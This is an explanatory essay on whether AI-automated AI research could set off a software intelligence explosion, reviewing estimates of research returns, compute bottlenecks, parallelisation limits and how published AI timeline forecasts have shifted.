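A count of the research tasks that AI can do shows how much effort AI might add to research, but the progress from that effort depends on how quickly good ideas run out. Suppose AI systems did all the work of improving AI software while the number of chips stayed fixed. Better software would let the same chips run more AI researchers, who would improve the software again, but each improvement would be harder to find than the last. If the number of AI researchers grew fast enough to make up for that, progress would keep accelerating, which forecasters call a software intelligence explosion. Otherwise, progress would speed up for a while and then fade.

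Software returns, which Davidson had ranked fourth among the inputs that determine the length of takeoff, also matter for arrival dates. An essay that Epoch AI published in support of timelines of several decades rejects a software intelligence explosion, mostly because of limits on experimental compute and real-world data. According to the essay, the popular arguments that AI will automate remote work in much less than ten years fail without such a speedup.

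### Why the outcome turns on one ratio

Most models of this feedback loop use an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

**dA/dt = δ × E^λ × A^(1−β)**

A is the quality of the software, usually its efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast A is rising. E is research effort and δ is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much a larger research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 0.5, researchers have to quadruple their effort to double the pace, because they get in each other's way and duplicate work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as the software improves. The returns to software research, r, are the ratio of the two:

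**r = λ / β**

When research effort and software efficiency have both grown steadily for years, r is also the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If software efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. Forecasters can therefore estimate r from historical data, before AI has automated any research.

Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A, because software that is twice as efficient runs twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. Substituting A for E makes the growth rate of software proportional to A^(λ−β), so the growth rate rises as A grows if r is above 1 and falls if r is below 1. With λ at 1 and β at 0.5, r is 2 and each doubling of A raises the growth rate by 41%. With β at 1.5, r is 0.67 and each doubling cuts the growth rate by 29%.

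Daniel Eth and Davidson's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025) illustrates this with an imaginary AI that produces one research paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the same chips run two AIs. The table continues the example for two cases, which differ only in how many papers each further doubling takes.

| Efficiency doubling | AIs at work | Papers needed, tripling each time | Months | Papers needed, rising by half each time | Months |
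|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2nd | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| 3rd | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| 4th | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

If the number of papers needed triples each time, r is about 0.63 and each doubling takes longer than the last. If it rises by half each time, r is about 1.7 and all the doublings together take only eight months, after which the formula gives infinite progress. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that nobody in the field seems to expect this. Researchers use such a formula for the part of the curve where it might fit, and assume that some limit applies before the end of the curve. Forethought likewise assumes that r must eventually fall to zero, because only so much progress is possible with a fixed number of chips.

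Progress can be very fast even when r is below 1. Forethought calculates that if the first doubling after full automation took a month and r were 0.7, software would improve about 30-fold in a little under a year, and then slow down. If r were 3, each doubling would take 63% as long as the one before.

### Estimates of r

In 2024, Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimated r for several kinds of software by comparing gains in efficiency with growth in the number of researchers. Davidson and Thomas Houlden estimated it for image recognition in 2025. In November of that year, Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r again, adding language models and measuring research effort by the number of papers published in each field.

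| Field | Estimate | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 |
| Image recognition | Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Image recognition | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Language models | Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer chess | Epoch AI, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.6 | – |
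| Linear programming, an optimisation method | Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.1 | – |
| Programs that solve logic problems | Epoch AI, 2024 | 3.5 | – |

Most of the central estimates are above 1, but every range except the one for language models includes 1. That exception would matter a lot if the measurement were sound, because AI researchers would most likely be built on language models.

Ho and Whitfill had limited confidence in this estimate of r. It measured research effort by counting papers on language processing, which leaves out useful work from other fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, which came largely from vision research. But counting vision papers too would include a great deal of work irrelevant to language. Academic research has probably grown more slowly than research in companies, so a broader count would show slower growth in effort and a higher r. For software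 progress, they had only an average growth rate and had to assume that progress had been constant, although reasoning models may have sped it up.

Disagreement about gains in algorithmic efficiency leads to disagreement about r. Staff at the leading AI companies have grown about 2.4-fold a year since late 2022. Dividing the logarithm of the yearly efficiency gain by that of staff growth gives an r of about 0.5 for the 1.6-fold gains in the small controlled experiments, and about 3.5 for the 20-fold gains that MIRI estimated.

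Forethought started from this evidence and adjusted it. Later stages of training and better tools multiply the gains from better training algorithms, which might double r, and new abilities that efficiency measures miss might double it again. This led to a best guess of 1 to 4, which Forethought then lowered to between 0.5 and 2 because all the data come from years when compute was growing along with the number of researchers. Each adjustment is a judgement that could move r across the threshold.

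### What fixed compute does to the estimate

Ho and Whitfill tried to calculate the last adjustment. They started from OpenAI's figures after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and counted both researchers and experimental compute as research effort. On the natural logarithmic scale that growth economists use, software efficiency was growing at 1.1 a year (threefold), compute at 1.3 (3.7-fold) and staff at 0.85 (2.3-fold). They gave compute a weight of 0.67, on the principle that in a competitive market an input's contribution equals its share of spending. They guessed that compute took between 59% and 75% of what companies spent on research. Effort then grew at the weighted average of the two rates:

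**r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.96**

This is just under the threshold. Counting only staff growth would have given 1.1 / 0.85, or about 1.3, which is above the threshold, so including compute as an input was enough to change the answer.

In a software intelligence explosion, though, compute stays fixed and only the number of AI researchers grows. If researchers have a weight of one third, doubling their number raises total effort by a third of a doubling. The feedback loop is therefore a third as strong, so the figure to compare with 1 is 0.96 × 0.33, or about 0.32. The same adjustment lowers Ho and Whitfill's estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and only the top of its range stays above 1.

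The weight on compute matters more here than any of the growth rates. A weight of 0.4 would double the result to 0.64, but the loop would pass the threshold only if the weight were below about 0.16. With the weight at 0.67, software efficiency would have to grow more than 30-fold a year to pass it. The spending shares are guesses, and the principle requires competition, so it fits poorly with the market for AI chips, which Nvidia dominates. But no plausible share of spending would bring compute's weight near 0.16.

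### How far researchers can replace compute

The constant weight in the calculation above assumes an elasticity of substitution of exactly 1 between researchers and compute. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace the other. If it is above 1, companies can make up for scarce compute with more researchers. If it is below 1, the two are complements, and once there are plenty of researchers, adding more achieves almost nothing.

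Research on this parameter most clearly led from a sensitivity finding to a measurement. Epoch AI argued in a blog post that the length of any software-only acceleration "depends crucially" on the elasticity, and added that "there's no good estimate of this key parameter that we know about." It therefore used an estimate for American manufacturing, 0.7, which it thought low enough to end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

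The Forethought report of March 2025 had assumed an elasticity of 1. Soon afterwards, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2025) calculated the maximum speed-up for each elasticity σ. If researchers and compute are equally important today, an unlimited supply of researchers working with today's compute can speed up progress by at most a factor of 2^(σ/(1−σ)).

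| Elasticity of substitution | Fastest possible progress, compared with today |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2× |
| 0.67 | 4× |
| 0.71 (close to the manufacturing estimate) | 6× |
| 0.83 | 32× |
| 0.87 | 102× |
| 0.91 | 1,024× |
| 1 | No limit |

Davidson took economists' estimates for other industries to imply limits on the speed-up of between 2× and about 100×, and thought any limit below 10× implausible. Unlimited brilliant AI researchers could run smaller experiments, design them better, stop them early and tune every part of the system, most of which has no equivalent in a washing-machine factory. The industrial estimates also come from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varied by a factor of about two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude, and they describe the effect of adding workers, not of making them cleverer or faster. In a survey of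 eight AI researchers, the median guess was that raising everyone to the level of the best employee would speed up AI progress sixfold.

On these grounds Davidson put the elasticity between 0.83 and 1. The exact value makes little difference until AI has increased research labour by about five orders of magnitude, so compute would slow an explosion late rather than prevent it from starting. Davidson gave a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow by five orders of magnitude in under a year without more hardware. He described the article as thrown together quickly.

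A reader of the article objected that the speed limits depend on the assumption that labour and compute are in balance now. If a single slow researcher did all the work, the same formula would put the limit at a few times that researcher's pace, which real companies have far exceeded. The reader estimated that over the previous 13 years, compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude and research labour by three or four, so it would be an astonishing coincidence if the two were in balance today. This objection weakens the sceptics' calculation more than Davidson's, but it also means that the elasticity alone can't determine the limit.

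### Two estimates from four companies

Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, then at MIT and Yale, posted a first attempt to measure the elasticity on 1 June 2025. They began with Davidson's article, noted that its main evidence came from factories, and said they would try to remedy this. Few studies of timeline parameters state such a motive. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu 2025), the finished paper, also explains how much depends on the elasticity's value.

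| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for a software intelligence explosion |
|---|---|
| Above 1 | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | r above 3, if compute has a weight of two thirds |
| Below 1 | Ideas must get easier to find as software improves |

The last condition is very unlikely to hold, and if it did, human researchers could set off an explosion without any help from AI.

Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that companies choose the cheapest mix of inputs. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a company that can easily swap one for the other buys much more compute per employee. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage rise in compute per employee for each 1% rise in the price of labour relative to compute.

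The baseline estimate of the elasticity of substitution between compute and researchers was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, which suggests that one can easily replace the other. A second estimate differed only in counting compute by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest model, since experiments may have to grow as models do. The elasticity fell to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically no different from zero, which would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

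Both results start from the fact that the companies' spending shifted from salaries toward compute. A calculation on a chip became much cheaper over the decade, and a company that spends more on something as its price falls must be buying enough extra to replace something else. But a near-frontier experiment became more expensive, because the largest models grew faster than chips became cheaper, and a company that spends more on something as its price rises probably can't do without it. The answer therefore depends on whether researchers need calculations or near-frontier experiments.

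The data are also too weak to settle the question. Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company in every year used one third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio taken from one news report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second calculation, this assumption keeps the number of frontier experiments constant, so they warned that the estimate "could be badly wrong". They estimated some wages from job advertisements, and their staff counts include people who are not researchers. They also had slight doubts about the baseline, because adding the size of training runs changed its result, which should not have happened if the baseline described research correctly.

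The remaining disagreement is about how large an experiment must be to be useful. Forethought and Davidson both argue that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. If doubling software efficiency lets a company run twice as many experiments and twice as many AI researchers, effort doubles whatever the elasticity, and the threshold returns to r = 1. This argument fails if every experiment must match the scale of the newest models, because those models also use the better algorithms and grow accordingly.

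Davidson replied that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run had fallen sharply over the past decade, but algorithmic progress had not slowed. Forethought adds that OpenAI predicted some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. A small run is enough to show that the transformer beats the LSTM, but in *Physics of Language Models*, small runs showed almost none of the differences between designs. Small runs can therefore find some improvements, but nobody knows what share.

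### The call for experiments

Ho and Whitfill concluded in November 2025 that theory and the statistics of published models had already provided most of the insight they could, and that researchers should run experiments instead. They wanted to know how much software progress comes from better data, because an intelligence explosion would be less likely if data accounted for a large share. They also proposed randomly assigning researchers larger or smaller compute budgets and comparing how much they discover, and testing how well algorithms that work in small training runs carry over to large ones.

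They expected these experiments to help but not to settle the question. Testing whether an idea works at the scale of the newest models takes as much compute as a frontier training run, which only a few companies have. Even good data could also be used in a bad model. One reader of their article doubted that such experiments would add much to ordinary machine-learning research, and preferred to study the real tasks that AI must take over and the obstacles to automating them, such as how many examples a system needs and whether it can learn on the job. The objection has some merit, because an estimate of r for fully automated research is of little use if automation stalls. But studying the tasks would not show whether progress accelerates once AI does them all.

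Researchers have since carried out some of the easier parts of this programme. In experiments in 2026, Patel and Han attributed more of the gain in pretraining to data than to model design, which by Ho and Whitfill's reasoning should lower the probability of an explosion. Gundlach and colleagues examined how improvements carry over from small scale to large in a paper published the same month as the call, as did the groups that trained larger models in 2026. None of these studies varied the number of researchers or the compute available to them, and estimating λ or the elasticity requires such variation.

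The companies could do it, because they allocate compute every day, but they have published only descriptions of activity. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Singularity Has a Distribution* that OpenAI's count of agent workdays measures neither effective research labour nor r, and that the growth of its compute over the same months makes the count even harder to interpret.

### Limits on parallel work and on the speed of the loop

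Whatever the elasticity, Jones's equation has the odd implication that a large enough research effort can produce any amount of progress in any length of time, as long as λ is above zero. Ho and Whitfill remarked that infinitely many copies of Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models, still could not deliver infinite progress in five minutes. The researchers would still have to run experiments and wait for the results. Ho and Whitfill mentioned an alternative model by Phil Trammell, now Epoch AI's head of economics, who developed the argument in a paper and a report in 2026.

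In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) calls the ability to divide, coordinate and recombine research a missing parameter. Davidson's 2023 model already had a parallelisation penalty, λ, but this only makes each additional researcher less useful. Trammell adds a ceiling on how much effort can be useful at one time, which rises only with better tools and methods, such as software that coordinates a team of AI agents.

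Two obstacles lower the ceiling. Some calculations in a training run have to wait for earlier ones, so adding chips allows more experiments at once but doesn't make any of them finish sooner. And a million AI researchers are useful only if they can avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and agree on what to try next. AI agents should coordinate more easily than people because they can start with identical knowledge and share every log, so automation might raise the ceiling a lot in a single jump. After that, the outcome depends on how fast the ceiling keeps rising.

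If the ability to work in parallel improves at least as fast as research effort grows, the usual threshold applies. If it improves more slowly than effort grows but faster than the software improves, an explosion still happens, but later. If it improves only fast enough to sustain steady growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising. In Trammell's model, an r below 1 still rules out an explosion, but an r above 1 no longer guarantees one.

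The new parameter can therefore only weaken the case for an explosion. Trammell also lists reasons to expect one that the model leaves out. AI researchers might become more intelligent as well as more numerous, they won't leave to found competitors, and developers may learn to make their thinking more varied than that of a human team of the same size.

Trammell thought that this parameter had "barely been studied" and proposed an experiment to measure it. Researchers would give larger and larger teams of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as making the training of a small language model more efficient, and compare how far each team gets in a fixed time. The time is fixed because ideas also get harder to find over a longer period, and that effect would be impossible to separate from the effect of team size. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly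 the ceiling rises. The experiment would cost less than a frontier training run, and outsiders could do it, though a small problem with a clear score is easier to divide among agents than the choice of what to research.

Ord reached a related conclusion by looking at the time between generations of AI. However large each improvement is, growth can't become infinite by any date unless this interval shrinks rapidly toward zero. Forethought had already considered this problem and thought companies could shorten training as algorithms improved. After a 30-fold gain in efficiency, for example, a developer could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. Ord thought an explosion would probably end once the interval could not get any shorter.

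An explosion without a vertical asymptote could still be enormous. Ord describes a class of curves that grow faster than any exponential but never become infinite. Li and colleagues found such a curve when they added a fixed delay to the loop. They took their illustrative values from Chan and colleagues, who put λ at 1.40 and β at 1.01, for an r of about 1.39. Without a delay, and with software doubling every 4.5 months at the start, the formula reaches infinity in about 17 months. With a six-month delay, it never does, but in the long run the total number of doublings grows by about 39% every six months.

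Li and colleagues also showed that perfect knowledge of r would not determine the date of the explosion. In their model, improvements arrive at random, and even a forecaster who knew every parameter would be about as unsure, relative to the time left, in the final weeks as at the beginning.

### Separating efficiency from capability

All the models so far treat research effort as a single quantity, so enough copies of a weak AI can replace a strong one. Ho and Whitfill pointed out that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would arguably have little effect on the world. Ord made the same criticism of the whole approach, which describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour but does not model the growth of intelligence.

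*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI published in October 2026, splits the loop into capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency, the amount of work a unit of compute does on those tasks. Tadepalli shows that an explosion needs both to improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that people still have to do limit overall progress. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of compute has to cover more tasks, and the supply of AI labour doesn't grow. Each therefore has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for an explosion.

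Tadepalli estimated r for efficiency by dividing an average of four published growth rates, 0.92 a year, by staff growth of 0.86 a year. The result is 1.07, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 2.52. The relevant rate is how quickly AI becomes more efficient to run, whereas most earlier estimates of r used training efficiency.

Capability was harder to measure because there is no complete list of research tasks. Tadepalli measured it by the length of task that AI can complete, which METR finds has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributed 46% of that growth to software rather than compute. METR's records of how long people took on 96 of its tasks give an estimate of how working hours divide between short and long tasks. By that estimate, each doubling of the length automates about 60% of the remaining work. The resulting return is 3.45, with an interval of 0.60 to 8.22.

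| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns in efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Returns in capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both together | – | – | 49% |

Tadepalli warned against reading the 49% as the probability of an explosion, since the simulations only span the published evidence. The firmer result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80% of the simulations. Many forecasters now follow the growth in task length, but AI that completes ever longer tasks could still fail to set off an explosion if it does not also get cheaper to run quickly enough.

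The estimate for capability depends on a strong assumption about long tasks. The data contain only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours, and none that took more than 18.5. The work that would hold back a nearly automated laboratory may take weeks or months. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring. If the hardest research tasks are difficult for reasons other than length, as Denain, Kwon and Ho's list suggests they might be, the return is lower.

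### Whether the dispute narrowed

Tadepalli then ran a formal sensitivity analysis, which Cotra's report lacked, to find which measurement would do most to resolve the question. Knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs. Knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%, and knowing the elasticity alone would remove only 2%.

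Like earlier analyses, this one can rank only the inputs in its model. Tadepalli's elasticity concerns how AI labour substitutes for human labour, and the model leaves out experimental compute, as Tadepalli acknowledged. If Whitfill and Wu's elasticity were included, it would probably rank near the top, because moving it from above 1 to below 1 changes the requirement from an r above 1 to one that is almost impossible to meet. Tadepalli's denominator also leaves out compute. Replacing its value of 0.86 with Ho and Whitfill's 1.15 lowers the return in efficiency from 1.07 to 0.80.

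The ranges estimated for returns to research effort have not narrowed. In Epoch AI's 2024 estimate for image recognition, the top of the range was three times the bottom. Ho and Whitfill's estimates a year later had about the same ratio for both images and language, and the top of Tadepalli's 95% interval is more than five times the bottom. For the elasticity of substitution between compute and research labor, forecasters used to rely on a single figure from manufacturing. They now have two estimates of their own, one far above 1 and the other at zero.

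In 2024 researchers argued mainly about r. By the end of 2026 they also disputed the elasticity of substitution, the size of experiments from which researchers can learn, the ceiling on parallel work, the time between generations, and the returns in capability. Most of these additions made an explosion harder to achieve, partly because it is easier to add a bottleneck to an equation than to model what a much more intelligent researcher would do.

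The longer list is still better than a single ratio because it separates questions that people had been answering together. Davidson and the sceptics at Epoch AI can now trace much of their disagreement to whether small experiments are informative, which researchers can test. The published probabilities do not show whether opinion has moved. Davidson's 10–40% was for five orders of magnitude of progress within a year, while Tadepalli's 49% was for acceleration that continues indefinitely at any speed, so a forecaster could consistently accept both.

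## Whether the forecasts became narrower

Since 2020, researchers have measured several inputs to timeline models much more carefully than Cotra could. If that work reduced the uncertainty about arrival dates, a forecast of the same event should now span fewer years. The simplest check is to compare percentiles. A forecast's 10th, 50th (median) and 90th percentiles are the dates by which the forecaster gives the event a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened.

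### Published ranges since 2020

The last column of the table divides the wait until the 90th percentile by the wait until the 10th, counting both from publication.

| Forecast | Event | 10th | 50th | 90th | Width in years | Latest ÷ earliest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | A developer can afford to train transformative AI | 2031 | 2052 | After 2100 | Over 69 | Over 7 |
| Cotra, 2022 | Transformative AI, with a lower bar | 2026 | 2040 | Not given | – | – |
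| Davidson, 2023 | AI could readily do all cognitive tasks | 2029 | 2043 | After 2100 | Over 70 | Over 12 |
| Davidson, 2023, with a lower compute requirement | Same | 2027 | 2033 | 2054 | 28 | 9 |
| GATE, Epoch AI | Artificial general intelligence | – | 2034 | – | – | – |
| Lifland, December 2025 | Full automation of coding at one company | 2027 | 2032 | 2085 | 58 | 39 |
| Kokotajlo, in Ord's essay | Transformative AI | 2027 | 2031 | After 2050 | Over 23 | – |

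Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo are forecasters at the AI Futures Project. Lifland's dates and the date for GATE, a later Epoch AI model that adds research automation to Cotra's approach, come from the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The GATE date has no range because it is the result of a single run with every parameter set to its median value. Kokotajlo's dates come from Toby Ord's essay *Broad timelines*. Kokotajlo gives a 28% chance that transformative AI arrives during the current US presidential term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for later, which puts his median in 2031.

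The early dates have moved much more than the late ones. Cotra's 2020 model gave about an 8% chance before 2030, and the 2022 update gave 15%. In a later exchange, Cotra gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 50% chance by 2031 or 2032 for a somewhat weaker milestone, about five times what the original model gave for those years. But forecasters still allow for very late arrival. A reader of Ord's essay pointed out that Kokotajlo's 10th and 90th percentiles for superintelligence, AI far beyond the best humans, are 2027 and 2195. Lifland's are 2028 and 2165.

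The gap between the 10th percentile and the median shrank from 21 years in Cotra's 2020 model to 14 in Davidson's and five in Lifland's, but it grew relative to the time remaining until the 10th percentile. The median was 3.0 times as far off as the 10th percentile for Cotra, 3.2 times for Davidson and 4.3 times for Lifland. These ratios are sensitive to small changes in the 10th percentile when that date is close. Making Lifland's 10th percentile six months later would cut the ratio in the last column from 39 to about 30.

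### What the comparison can't show

The forecasters predicted different events. Cotra's 2020 forecast was for when someone could afford the training run, which comes before anyone builds the system. Davidson's event requires enough chips to run the AI in place of everyone who does cognitive work. Lifland's concerns only software engineering, and occurs when an AI company would rather lay off all its human engineers than stop using AI to write code. Coding is only part of cognitive work, so an earlier median for Lifland's event is unsurprising.

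Survey forecasts depend heavily on how a milestone is defined. Sarma and colleagues report that a 2023 survey of AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Much of that 69-year difference arises because full automation also requires businesses to use the machines. Rewording a question about the same milestone can also move the answer by 10 to 15 years, as much as the difference between many rows of the table.

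Some percentiles were also less carefully considered than others. A reader who graphed the probabilities in Cotra's 2022 update found a dip in the late 2020s. The update gave a 10% chance by 2026, only 5 percentage points more over the next four years, and then 20 more over the following six. The argument for faster progress gave no reason to expect such a lull. Cotra had chosen the dates one at a time, by judgement, so the 10th percentile could easily have been a year or two later.

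In 2026, the AI Futures Project began stating its forecasts on the assumption that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it. Earlier forecasts had been unclear on this point, and some of the forecasters had already been making the assumption. The assumption removes one possible cause of very late dates, so it can narrow a forecast's range even if the forecasters have learned nothing new about AI. In 2022, a commenter on Cotra's update warned that if regulation delays AI by 20 years, every forecast of this kind will have left out one of the most decisive factors.

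### Rerunning Davidson's model with measured inputs

A cleaner test keeps the event and the model fixed and changes only the inputs. John Crox did this in 2025 with Davidson's model, replacing Davidson's growth rates with Epoch AI's measurements and revising the estimate of how much AI research AI could already do. Astral Codex Ten based much of its retrospective on the results.

| Change to the model | Year of full automation |
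|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Faster growth in compute and algorithms | Late 2034 |
| Revised automation estimate | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

Crox kept Davidson's value of 1.25 for software returns and raised the growth of research inputs to 2.4-fold a year. He did this to match Epoch AI's threefold yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency, since 2.4 to the power of 1.25 is about 3. He also raised the yearly growth in the share of the world's chips used to train AI from 55% to 150%.

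Crox judged that AI systems of late 2024 could do between 1% and 10% of AI research tasks, with a central estimate of 2.5%. He estimated that training those systems had used about 10²⁷ effective FLOP. In Davidson's schedule, AI that can do all tasks takes six orders of magnitude more effective FLOP to train than AI that can do 1% of them. By placing the 2024 systems on that schedule, Crox estimated that full automation would require 2 × 10³² FLOP, nearly four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10³⁶.

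The two changes combine almost as the formula T = D / g implies. The original forecast put full automation 18 years after 2022, the model's reference year for algorithms. Faster growth multiplies that wait by about 0.71 and the lower requirement multiplies it by 0.56, which gives about seven years, or 2029. This is close to the model's result of late 2028.

Only the first change rests mainly on measurements. Crox acknowledged that the share of research AI could do was hard to estimate from data, and that a true value of 0.25% or 15% would change the result substantially. The size of the gap was still Davidson's guess. According to Astral Codex Ten, the model gives 2030 when run with Epoch AI's numbers, but that date also depends on the automation estimate. The 2030 date is Crox's average of three scenarios, which range from 2026 to 2035. With the measured growth rates alone, the model gives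 late 2034.

The range from 2026 to 2035 isn't a probability interval either. Crox made the extreme scenarios by setting all the inputs to fast values or all of them to slow values, and assigned no probability to either scenario. The rerun therefore shows how much the better inputs moved the central date, but not whether they made the forecast more certain.

### Two sets of growth figures

Crox reported that effective compute was growing 12-fold a year and that Davidson's model had assumed 2.5-fold. Astral Codex Ten, citing Crox's work, puts these figures at 10.7-fold and 3.6-fold.

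| Source | Expected growth per year | Measured growth per year | Expected, in orders of magnitude | Measured, in orders of magnitude | Measured ÷ expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crox | 2.5× | 12× | 0.40 | 1.08 | 2.7 |
| Astral Codex Ten | 3.6× | 10.7× | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.9 |

The measured figures barely differ. Both multiply a threefold gain from algorithms by the growth in physical compute, which Crox took to be at least fourfold. Astral Codex Ten used 3.6-fold, the product of separate trends in spending, chip prices and the length of training runs. (The number 3.6 therefore appears twice in the blog post with different meanings, once for measured physical compute and once for the growth in effective compute that Cotra and Davidson had expected.)

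The expected figures differ more because growth in Davidson's model is not constant. Crox's 2.5-fold figure applies to the years before investors "wake up" to AI's potential, under the default settings. In Davidson's own summary, effective compute then grows by about 0.7 orders of magnitude (fivefold) a year, and growth later slows to 0.4 (2.5-fold). The average is about 3.2-fold, so an expected rate of 3.6-fold is reasonable for a period that includes some of the faster years.

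Crox described AI inputs as growing about five times faster than the model had estimated, which is 12 divided by 2.5. But the time needed to cross a gap depends on orders of magnitude, and by that measure growth was 1.9 to 2.7 times as fast. The date still came only 29% closer. Davidson had already assumed that investment would accelerate later, so the new rates partly brought forward growth already in the model. The model also caps the share of the world's chips that one training run can use at 10%, and faster growth reaches that cap sooner.

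Davidson had roughly anticipated the size of the change. In the 2023 report, he assumed that software efficiency would double every two and a half years, called this conservative, and estimated that a more aggressive assumption would bring full automation two to five years closer. The measured doubling time was shorter than the one to two years Davidson had found for specific fields, and Crox's new inputs, including those for compute, brought the forecast date of full automation just over five years closer.

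### Shifts, faster growth and better knowledge

A new forecast can have a different median, or a range that is shorter in years, either because arrival is closer or because forecasters know more. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is an example of a changed median. Kokotajlo's median for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030, partly because both now thought the length of task AI can complete was doubling faster. Kokotajlo changed the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, he also lowered the task length needed to automate coding from three years to one.

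A shorter doubling time and a lower threshold explain most of Kokotajlo's shift. At the end of 2025, his forecast date was nearly four years away. Shortening the doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 cuts that wait by 27%, which moves the date to late 2028. Making the threshold one-third as long saves another 1.6 doublings, or about six months, which moves it to spring 2028. This rough arithmetic assumes a steady doubling time. The shorter doubling time came partly from new data, but the lower threshold was a judgement. We can't tell from either change how much wider or narrower the range became.

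Davidson's two simulations show how a range can shrink just because arrival is closer. Lowering the median compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 10³¹ FLOP shortened the wait, much as faster growth would, and narrowed the gap between the 20th and 80th percentile dates from 38 years to 15. Davidson ran both simulations for the same report, the second to cover readers who thought the requirement was lower, so the narrowing did not come from new evidence. Relative to the wait, the uncertainty fell much less. The 80th percentile was 5.1 times as far off as the 20th in the main simulation and 4.0 times in the other.

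Crox published no distribution, but if the faster inputs brought every date in Davidson's distribution 29% closer, the gap between the 10th percentile and the median would fall from 14 years to 10, while proportional uncertainty would stay the same.

The AI Futures Project's mid-2026 update is the best candidate for real narrowing. Using the parameters of one of its authors, who had not published a forecast with the group before, the model gave a 70% chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Half a year earlier, with Lifland's parameters, the model did not reach 90% until 2062. Part of the difference comes from using another person's parameters, and the assumption that nothing slows AI down may also have contributed.

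A change of method probably mattered more. AI Futures Project had been using the length of tasks that AI can complete to predict when coding would be automated, but nobody knows what length that requires. Its new preferred input is uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. A simple version of the method needs three numbers, for which Kokotajlo's median estimates were an uplift of 2 today, 20 when coding is automated, and a doubling time of five months for the uplift minus one:

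**Months to automated coding = 5 × log₂((20 − 1) / (2 − 1)) ≈ 21**

The current uplift is hard to measure, as METR's trials showed. Kokotajlo treated 1.04 as roughly the lowest plausible value, which would lengthen the wait to 44 months. An internal survey at Anthropic gave an average of 4, which would shorten it to 13 months. These waits differ by about two and a half years, whereas the assumption about whether each doubling of task length is easier than the last could move the date by two decades. The forecasters therefore made the model less sensitive mainly by replacing an input that nobody could determine precisely, rather than by measuring it better.

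The forecasters also estimated when coding would be automated from task length and from AI companies' revenue, and all three methods gave similar dates. This agreement is weaker evidence than it would be from independent methods, because the same people estimated the parameters for all three. They acknowledged that they might have been subconsciously biased toward their existing views. Lifland had also seen the results of the simplified uplift model before choosing parameters for the full version. The new forecaster found the model's answers too confident and lowered the probabilities to 60% by 2030 and 80% by 2035.

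### Expert disagreement in 2026

Forecasters' estimates had not converged by early 2026, which suggests that research had not settled the main questions. Sarma and colleagues reported that some credible forecasters, including leaders of the top AI companies, expected human-level AI within one to four years, whereas the median estimate in the 2023 survey of AI researchers was 2047. A commenter on Ord's essay gave a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50% chance within five.

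The company leaders' dates and the survey median are more than 15 years apart, though the milestones are not identical. Both fall within the 80% interval of Kokotajlo, a well-known forecaster, so the gap between them is smaller than his stated uncertainty. It is also not clear that the disagreement is about a number someone could measure. Different definitions explain some of it, but Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions even when they use the same definitions.

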